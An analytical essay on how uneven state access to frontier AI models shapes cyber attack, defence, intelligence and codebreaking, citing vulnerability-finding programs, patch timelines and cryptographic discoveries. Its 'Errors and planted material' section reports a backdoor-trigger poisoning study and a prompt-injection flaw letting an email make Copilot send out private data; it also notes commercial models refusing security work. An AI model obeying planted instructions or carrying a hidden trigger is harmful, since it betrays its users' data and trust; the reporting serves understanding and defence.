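Much less is publicly known about how Western governments use models to hack, though they have probably at least experimented. The NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign networks, was an early user of Mythos, and its British counterparts reportedly also had access. No detailed public account seems to exist of what either did with the model. They may have been looking for flaws in their own systems, in other countries' systems or in both.

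The Pentagon has also bought access to generative models openly, awarding contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI said its work could include cyber defence. Neither of the restrictions Anthropic later sought in its contract would in itself have prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude to break into a foreign network, though this is not evidence that it did so.

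Western governments discuss the subject in general terms. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. The best-documented government uses are defensive, such as CISA's work with Mythos Preview.

This gap in the record is weak evidence of which countries use AI most. American companies publish their reports to expose misuse, and an American agency that uses a model under contract is an ordinary customer. The agency's requests may also be secret, or run on machines where the developer can't see them. Chinese developers could report on Western hackers who use their services, but a Western agency that wanted to use Kimi or DeepSeek would probably download the weights and run the model itself.

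## Who gains in cyber conflict when access is uneven?

A state that gets a better model before its rivals do can use it to repair its own networks or to break into theirs. How much it gains from each depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender must spend to prevent it. Two academic articles from before today's models explain why it is too simple to say that hacking favours attackers. Many people assume it does because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard everything.

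### Skill and scale

Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), argues that the balance between attack and defence depends mainly on organisational skill. Copying malicious code costs almost nothing, but an attacker needs people who can study the target, adapt the code to it and stay hidden. A defender needs people who know which machines the organisation owns, install updates and notice intruders. Opponents differ in these skills and in what they want to achieve, so Slayton thinks the balance exists only between a particular attacker and a particular defender.

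Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The attackers had to learn how the plant's equipment worked and break it without anyone noticing. She estimated that this very likely cost them much more than it cost Iran to defend itself. Stealing email from a badly run ministry would have been far cheaper. By her reasoning, a generative AI model helps whichever side lacks a skill that the model can supply.

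Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), found that growing investment by both sides may favour attackers at first and defenders later. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, trace this result to two features of software. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed, and software that does not change has a limited number of flaws.

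As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds any given flaw with probability a, the defender finds and fixes it with probability d, and they search independently. On average, the attacker has 100 × a × (1 − d) usable flaws.

| Attacker's chance of finding a flaw | Defender's chance of finding it | Usable flaws out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
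| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 |

When both sides find few flaws, the defender has rarely fixed the ones the attacker finds, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once both find more than half, the defender has fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds, and further effort on both sides helps the defender. Unequal access matters more than either effect. Suppose there are 100 flaws, each side has a 10% chance of finding each one, and a model raises that chance to 50%. On average, the attacker gets 45 usable flaws if only it has the model, and five if only the defender does.

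In much important software, extra effort by both sides still seems to favor attackers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

The formula assumes nobody adds new code, but companies add it all the time, and models write more and more of it. The security firm Veracode found that about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). So the supply of flaws may not run out as the theory predicts. The formula also assumes the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender.

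### A head start for defenders

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders the better model first. The company offered members up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. The project's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which together make or support much of the world's software.

Other countries also benefit from this kind of head start. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital in Kenya and the Russian army can both install the repair. By contrast, a government that uses a new flaw to spy usually keeps the flaw secret. But the members mostly scan software they make or rely on, and they have little reason to look for flaws in a small country's tax system or in software used only in China.

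In May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. The Hacker News reported that by October the partners' total for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500. Partners and others had so far rated more than 33,000 of them critical or high. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times as great, because only some partners had answered its survey. It isn't clear how many of the flaws the partners have fixed.

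The evidence is better for repairs to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the following counts for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Those that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
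| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws reported to them, or about 12%. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of those flaws may not be real. The patches protect only people who install them.

Critics doubt some of these numbers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found just 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 1,654 marked as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*,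 the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding data and asking people to trust it.

These objections are good reasons to discount the headline totals, especially for severe flaws. But maintainers have patched hundreds of the flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 more in its own browser, so the models do find real problems in large numbers. The critics and Anthropic agree that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as models find them.

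Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of flaws. In May, the company said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average presumably leaves out the rest. Companies move faster when they fix their own code. In the first three weeks of a new Anthropic security tool, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using a weaker model, Opus 4.7.

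It is hard to tell how many attacks the repairs have prevented. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws and knows of attackers exploiting only two of them. Perhaps the others were repaired in time, or perhaps attackers weren't interested in them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a clearer case, in which Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database program in July 2025. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the maintainers patched it before the attackers could use it.

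### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof about a program and having a computer check each step. Such a proof can rule out every flaw of a certain type, whereas a patch usually removes one flaw. Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected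 for years, and patched some of them before completing a proof.

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, and a 100-byte input can take more than 10^240 values, far too many to test. Some of the new proofs cover every input up to a set size and show that none can make a particular test program, built from the library, crash with a memory error. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the defender has found every flaw of that type within those limits, so a better model won't help the attacker find another.

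*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a proof covers only the mathematical model of the program and the properties that someone has specified. A proof about memory errors doesn't stop an intruder with a stolen password, and it may no longer apply after someone changes the code. So far, the proofs are better evidence of what defenders could do in a few years than of how safe networks are now. If the method spreads, every state that uses the libraries will benefit, whether or not it has access to Claude.

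### Keeping a flaw secret

A government that learns of a software flaw first can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. If it keeps the flaw secret, its own citizens usually stay exposed too, because they often use the same software as the people it spies on.

The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in 2017. An agency that discovers or buys knowledge of an unknown flaw submits it to a board with members from intelligence, defence and civilian agencies. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it would be for spying or policing. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret. It has exceptions, such as for flaws covered by agreements with foreign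 partners. US intelligence officials reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but they did not report how many it had kept secret.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products in the country to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, often before a patch exists. The rules also restrict what researchers may publish and forbid them to give undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry's information reaches the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese groups were using more zero-days, though it offered little public proof.

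The American process formally restrains the agencies, but outsiders can't check how well. It applies to flaws the government already knows about, and American companies have no general duty to report flaws they find in their own products. China's rule gives the state early knowledge of flaws companies find, and the public rules contain no comparable test of whether the intelligence services may use a flaw.

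Some Glasswing members also do business in China. If China's rule on reporting software flaws covers their products, a flaw that Mythos finds could reach the Chinese government before customers have a patch. That could reduce the advantage that American developers' models give the United States. There is no public evidence that a flaw has reached the Chinese government this way.

Washington is also building Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse announced in July 2026 to coordinate repairs of software flaws that companies report voluntarily. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, welcomed it but noted that public accounts leave out how it will decide which patches come first. Gold Eagle is separate from the equities process, and nobody outside the government knows whether American government hackers will see the reports before software makers have fixed the flaws.

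AI puts pressure on the equities process, through which a government decides whether to disclose or keep the software flaws it finds. A board that examines flaws one at a time could handle dozens a year, but not the thousands an agency might find with a frontier model. Models could also shorten the time a flaw stays secret. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. But if rivals can download a similar model six months after the agency gets its own, they may find many of the same flaws. A government that kept a flaw would then have less time to use it for spying, and its own networks would be in greater danger afterward.

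### How much of the head start survives

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders patch. Suppose a frontier model finds a set of flaws today and rivals get an equally good model L months later. If defenders patch half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share still unpatched when rivals catch up is 2^(−L/h).

| Lag | Half-life of 1 month | Half-life of 3 months | Half-life of 12 months |
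|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6% | 40% | 79% |
| 6 months | 2% | 25% | 71% |
| 8 months | 0.4% | 16% | 63% |

Most estimates of the lag from 2026 fall within the range in the table. After six months, a quarter of the flaws are still open if the half-life is three months, and 71% are if it is 12 months. To cut the share from 71% to 25% without faster patching, a government would have to hold its rivals back for two years instead of six months. Faster patching therefore seems a more realistic aim than longer restrictions on access.

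Real half-lives vary widely. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on CISA's list of flaws already being exploited has risen from 32 days to 43. That corresponds to a half-life of about 1.4 months, but these are the flaws that defenders have most reason to fix. The open-source flaws in Anthropic's count seem to stay open much longer. If the reports were about three months old on average, as the company's earlier counts suggest, and 88% of the flaws were still open, the half-life is about 16 months. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic misses some patches and some of the reported flaws aren't real.

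The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what a government could gain by attacking during the lag. With a lag of six months and a half-life of three, the average flaw stays open for about 3.2 months before rivals catch up, compared with about 5.1 months if the half-life is 12. Slow patching therefore helps the state with the best model first, and then helps its rivals once they catch up.

The model simplifies by treating all flaws as equally useful and assuming that rivals learn nothing until the lag is over. But according to Aspen Digital, the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older Claude models and better supporting software. The head start in finding flaws may therefore be shorter than in writing exploits for them.

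A patch can also show attackers what the flaw was. Aspen Digital cites an average of less than a day between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation. That average probably includes flaws that attackers were using before disclosure, but it is still far shorter than the 43 days a typical repair takes.

Finally, an attacker may need only one open flaw. If a network depended on ten of the flaws and each independently had a 25% chance of being open, the chance of at least one being open would be 94%. With a half-life of one month, that chance would be about 15%. In practice the flaws aren't independent, because an organisation that leaves one unpatched is likely to leave others unpatched too.

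### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those that rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. The British government found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. It also found that 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

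Many of these organisations have survived because attackers were too busy to attack them. Suppose an attack costs $2,000 in labour and has a 1% chance of bringing in $100,000. The attacker loses $1,000 on average. If a model cuts the cost to $200, each attempt earns $800 on average, even though the target is no weaker. Murphy and Stone expect many more attacks for this reason. The cheap, persistent attacks of autumn 2026, which mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, fit their prediction.

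The argument about companies and criminals also applies to states. An intelligence service doesn't need a break-in to make money, but it has a limited number of skilled staff. It might never have assigned a team to break into a small country's fisheries ministry, but it might be willing to use a model to attempt it.

Defenders can use models too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation saved over $2 million per breach on average, though those organisations were probably better run to begin with. A trailing-edge organisation may have nobody to check a model's findings or to take responsibility if a repair breaks something.

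The need to keep systems running is a serious obstacle to fast patching. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent defending a vulnerable machine and another attacking the other team's identical machine. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

| Result | Share of 46 team entries |
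|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other machine | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and its services stayed up throughout | 23.9% |
| It did both and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when patching a flaw counted as success. The difference disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running. More than half of the teams that patched a flaw failed to keep everything running, though other mistakes caused some of these failures.

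The contests showed no inherent advantage for attackers, but they are weak evidence that none exists. By the strictest standard, attackers succeeded nearly twice as often as defenders, and 46 entries are too few to tell whether that was chance. The defending agents started with full control of their machines, which real defenders often lack. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the agents' software, and they urge defenders to adopt similar tools. Most importantly, both sides used the same model, and nobody seems to have published a similar contest in which one side's model was six months newer.

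### Leading powers, middle powers and weak states

The United States probably gains most from uneven access, especially in attack, because its agencies can learn early what new models can do and exploit flaws that other governments can't yet find. Its advantage over China is smaller and has to be renewed with each new model, because Chinese developers are only months behind and Chinese companies must report flaws to the state. Both countries also have enormous numbers of machines to protect. The American gain in defense depends on companies and agencies patching quickly, and many are slow to do so.

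Capable middle powers, such as Britain and Japan, should gain more in defence than in attack. They use much of the software that Glasswing members repair, and they have staff who can install the patches. They still have to scan their own government systems, and ordinary access to a frontier model may be little help with that. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. The Hacker News reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 50 tasks in a set of hacking tests for ordinary customers, but completed 34 of them for security teams that Anthropic had approved to carry out test attacks.

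An open model can fill part of this gap. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence, so the company used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A middle power with trained staff could do the same. It would be reasonably well placed against criminals and most states, but still at a disadvantage against a leading power determined to get in.

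Weak states are likely to be worse off in cyber defence. They can install the same patches as everyone else, but attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixes, then target machines that have not been updated. Free access to a frontier model would not help these states much without more skilled staff.

North Korea is poor but has a skilled hacking service. It has relatively few networks connected to the internet, while its opponents have many. Models that make hacking easier can therefore help it more than they hurt it, even if it always uses older ones.

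## How does uneven access change intelligence power?

An intelligence service that breaks into a network still has to translate, sort and interpret the files it collects. It also has to protect its own secrets from rivals who are doing the same. A slightly older model is good enough for much of this work, so the spread of open-weight models helps many services. Codebreaking is the main exception, because the most serious publicly known discoveries came from unreleased American models.

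### Collecting and sorting

Generative AI models help intelligence services least where collection depends on physical access. A state without satellites, cable taps or informants doesn't gain them by downloading a model such as Kimi. But any state can gather foreign newspapers, court records and social media posts, and a model makes these far more useful to a service with few people to read them.

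AI translation probably helps small intelligence services most, relative to where they started. A service with no Tigrinya speakers may now be able to get the gist of a Tigrinya document in seconds. It often doesn't need the newest model, since open models came close to GPT-5 on multilingual questions in 2025. A large service that already employs linguists gains less, although AI translation can free its linguists to work on difficult recordings.

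Large intelligence services have more to gain from using models to sort material because they hold far more of it unread. In an invented example, one in every 1,000 unread messages is useful, and a model flags 90% of the useful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Each day | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Messages collected | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Messages that staff can read | 2,000 | 100,000 |
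| Unread messages | 8,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Useful messages among them | 8 | 9,900 |
| Useful messages that the model flags | 7 | 8,910 |
| False alarms | 80 | About 98,900 |

The large service finds over a thousand times as many useful messages as the small one, but only one in twelve of the messages it flags is useful. Checking them all would take more time than its staff have in a day. The small service can check all of its flags in less than 5% of its reading time.

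A model with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would cut the large service's false alarms to about 9,900, so nearly half of the flagged messages would be useful. The same improvement would save the small service only about 72 false alarms a day. A better model is therefore worth much more to the large service. Computing costs would hardly matter to either service. If a message averages 200 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, the large service could have a model read every message for about $2,000 a day.

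### Analysis

Models can also draft reports, compare explanations and estimate how likely an event is. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. They also estimated that the more than five million AI chips in the United States could together produce several times as much text every day as all the books ever written. But analysis is limited by shortages of good information and of decision-makers' attention, and models don't directly supply either.

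A small foreign ministry with two people covering all of Africa might still gain a great deal from a model, which can help them follow forty more countries in some detail. A large service already has specialists on those countries, who know which sources have lied before and can ask colleagues for secret reports that the small ministry will never see.

### Which services use generative models?

American agencies have one of the longest public records of using generative AI. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises public and commercial material and answers follow-up questions. That month Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet so that the agencies could use the model with secret information. The NSA later used Mythos. Segal adds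 that Claude supported American military operations in Iran, but he does not describe what it did.

The most direct evidence for Britain is a September 2024 Financial Times article by Richard Moore and William Burns, then the heads of MI6 and the CIA. They said their services used generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find important information in large collections of data. They gave no measure of how much it helped, and both had reason to make their services look modern.

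The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had built its own language model and trained it on intercepted Palestinian communications. The reporters drew on a former officer's public talk and interviews with former officials. According to +972, the training data contained about 100 billion words of Arabic, including spoken dialects that commercial models handled badly. The reporters could not establish whether the unit had started using the model.

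The Israeli project shows that an intelligence service with many intercepts can build a model that no AI company sells. Any government can download open weights, but few have billions of words of private conversation to train them on. At this stage of the work, relevant recordings may matter more than access to the newest general model.

The evidence on China comes mostly from documents about what its military wants or proposes, such as tenders and patent applications, which don't show whether analysts use the resulting tools. *Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 report by the security company Recorded Future, examined patent applications, procurement records and academic papers. It concluded that the People's Liberation Army had probably adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. In one patent application, a military academy proposed training a model on secret as well as public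 intelligence.

Researchers linked to the Chinese military have built at least one such model, ChatBIT, which Reuters described in November 2024. They made it by fine-tuning an early version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended it for gathering and processing intelligence, but did not say whether any unit had used it. ChatBIT is good evidence that open American weights reached military researchers in China, but it does little to show that Chinese intelligence improved as a result.

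None of these accounts shows that a service with a newer model produced better intelligence than one with an older model. The agencies that could make the comparison keep their results secret.

### Errors and planted material

Models often get something wrong when they answer questions about the news, a task close to the work of an open-source analyst. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with the sources. Newer models may do better, but an analyst still has to trace an important claim back to the original document.

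The damage from a model's mistake depends on the task. If a model overlooks one intercepted message out of thousands, the service is no worse off than if nobody had read it. A confidently worded but false summary for a minister can do much more harm. So can a mistake when a security service uses a model to decide whom to suspect, as critics of the Israeli project have warned.

Allies that use the same model may also mistake a shared error for confirmation. Suppose two intelligence services each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of questions. If the errors come from a shared model, that could rise to 10%, and the services' agreement would make the mistakes more convincing.

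An opponent can plant false material for a model to find. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in 33% of its tests. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found a rate of about 5%, and most of those cases involved subjects that few other websites covered. The lower figure probably reflects ordinary use better. But intelligence analysts spend much of their time on obscure subjects with few sources, where planting false material is easiest.

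Planted documents can also change the model itself if a developer trains on them. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. The number hardly changed as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more text. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that an opponent could just as easily make a model favour one side in a border dispute.

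A planted document can contain instructions to the model as well as false information. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have let an outsider's email make the assistant send out private data. Microsoft fixed it and knew of no affected customers. Intelligence services face this danger because they feed their models documents written by their enemies. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state manipulating another state's intelligence model in this way, though a victim would have little reason to announce it.

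### The attack on HAWK

Encryption can fail because a programmer made a mistake turning an algorithm into software, or because the mathematics is weaker than its designers thought. A programming mistake affects one product, and a patch can fix it, while a mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the algorithm, even those programmed correctly.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude, which had already found programming mistakes in encryption software, had also found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or software update and whether anyone altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

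HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could break the scheme faster, but they had not worked out whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key for a small version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

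The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, but it would need keys twice as long to regain its original security, which would remove much of its appeal. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that HAWK's designers had withdrawn it the day after the announcement. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did not give spies access to anything.

The attack matters because it was cheap to develop. Finding and checking it took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher who supervised Claude knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. A government with access to the model could easily have afforded the same work, whereas building a team of first-rate codebreakers takes decades.

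Experts would still have to check some results. Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as earlier ones, but it needs about 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

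Some claimed cryptographic attacks are easier to check than others, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovers the key. A claim to have sped up an attack that nobody can run is much harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. Large intelligence services such as the NSA employ many mathematicians who can do this, while a small service might waste months on a mistaken claim.

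Less famous ciphers may be easier targets. Mythos Preview broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-powered devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still safe, but Anthropic expects that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny and may have serious weaknesses. A government that designed its own cipher to avoid relying on American standards could be at risk, because fewer friendly experts will have tested it.

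### The December findings

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers found the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

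On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum ones.

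Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, not the ones in Anthropic's announcement. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain a national security matter and did not think criminals would be able to exploit it.

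On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, and that they had "promptly reported" them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They mentioned no other government. People have taken this to mean that the US government was told first, although the companies did not explicitly say so.

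The US government probably knew for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private conversations began in the summer. His unnamed sources said the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. Two days after the joint statement, Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the work.

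Access to the knowledge was very uneven. The American government learned of the weaknesses from companies on its soil, Britain from its closest intelligence partner, and most other governments presumably from the news. Because Britain has no frontier developer of its own, its old alliance helped it more in this case than a national model would have.

Washington may make this advantage permanent. The possible NSA rules that Constantin describes could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see findings first. They might also limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Seeing findings first would help the NSA both break foreign codes and protect American ones. There is no public evidence that it has used the new discoveries to read anyone's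 messages.

A monopoly on the discoveries may not last. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third with an equally good model could too. The earlier estimate put the American companies' internal models seven to ten months ahead of the best open ones. If that gap holds for codebreaking, and the companies made their discoveries between June and August 2026, a Chinese developer might make similar ones between January and June 2027. This is a rough guess, because nobody has published a measurement of the lag in codebreaking. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but most governments have given themselves much longer.

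### Why stored messages are at risk

Two computers usually begin a secure connection by using public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the conversation with a faster cipher such as AES. An eavesdropper who records everything may be unable to read it today. But if they later learn to break the public-key step, they can recover the key from the recording and decrypt the whole conversation. The NSA warned in December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The NSA's own rules, leaked in 2013, allowed it to keep encrypted messages for as long as it took to break them.

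Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, devised a test of the danger. Suppose information must stay secret for x years, replacing the old encryption will take y years, and attackers will be able to break that encryption z years from now. If x + y > z, some secrets will come out too early. For example, Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, about four years away. If one of those systems carries diplomatic messages that must stay secret for 20 years, attackers who can break the old encryption at any time in the next 24 years could expose some of those messages too early.

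New encryption can't protect messages that a foreign service has already copied. A rival that learns to break the old encryption three years after the United States could therefore still read the messages it collected in 2026, though some of them would matter less by then. States that can tap major cables and afford to store what they collect gain the most from this. A small state that later learns to break the same encryption can't recover traffic it never recorded.

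A weakness in a signature scheme such as HAWK is useful to an attacker only while the victim's computer still trusts the scheme. During that time, an attacker who can forge signatures might send the victim a false software update. Unlike a weakness in encryption, it doesn't help the attacker read old recordings. The American deadlines partly reflect this difference, with 2030 for encryption keys on the most important systems and 2031 for signatures.

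Part of the switch to post-quantum encryption has already happened. Whitehouse said that it protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people with reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Machines with encryption built into the hardware are harder to switch, because their owners may have to replace the hardware. These machines can include military equipment, so the traffic that takes longest to become safe may be among the most useful to spies.

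### What nobody outside knows

The companies have withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The cost of an attack is also unknown. The NSA told operators to remove several algorithms that it does not approve for government use, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but it did not say that anyone had weakened them. The agency accepts longer, 3,072-bit RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch. The Financial Times reported that the discoveries do not break 2,048-bit RSA, according to Bloomingbit in December 2026. Both points suggest that RSA, the most widely known public-key system, is not about to fail, but they don't show that it is unaffected.

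It is also unclear whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* on 3 December, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offered three possible explanations for the warnings. Someone might have found a better attack for ordinary computers, a better attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. No public information favoured any of the three.

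Two days later, the companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics of the encryption. This makes error correction an unlikely explanation but leaves the other two open. Which of the two is right matters for the balance of power. An attack that runs easily on an ordinary computer would help any state that learned the method, while an attack that needs a large quantum computer would help only the few that might one day build one.

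The secrecy may delay hostile intelligence services, but it also prevents most governments from judging which of their systems to replace first. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She is probably right in the long run, but even a year's delay would protect any messages that governments moved to the new standards in the meantime.

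### What a foreign provider can learn

A government that rents a model reveals its requests to the provider. If a trade ministry has a foreign model translate its negotiating position, that position is on the provider's machines before the talks begin. An intelligence analyst's questions can reveal even more, because they show which people and places the service is watching and what it has failed to find out. Encryption doesn't solve this, since the model normally has to process requests in readable form.

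Even without reading a government's requests, a provider could learn something from the account records. A sudden rise in requests from a defence ministry at two in the morning might suggest a crisis. A few thousand pages of Armenian from an intelligence service that usually sends Arabic would suggest a new interest.

An AI provider's government may be able to demand the data the provider holds. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the US government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. How far this power extends to questions put to an AI model isn't publicly settled. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Storing the data in the customer's country may not protect it from such demands. In June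 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data held for France would never go to American authorities without French consent.

These laws show what a government could ask for. There is no publicly known case of the United States or China using another state's AI queries for intelligence, but any such use would almost certainly be secret.

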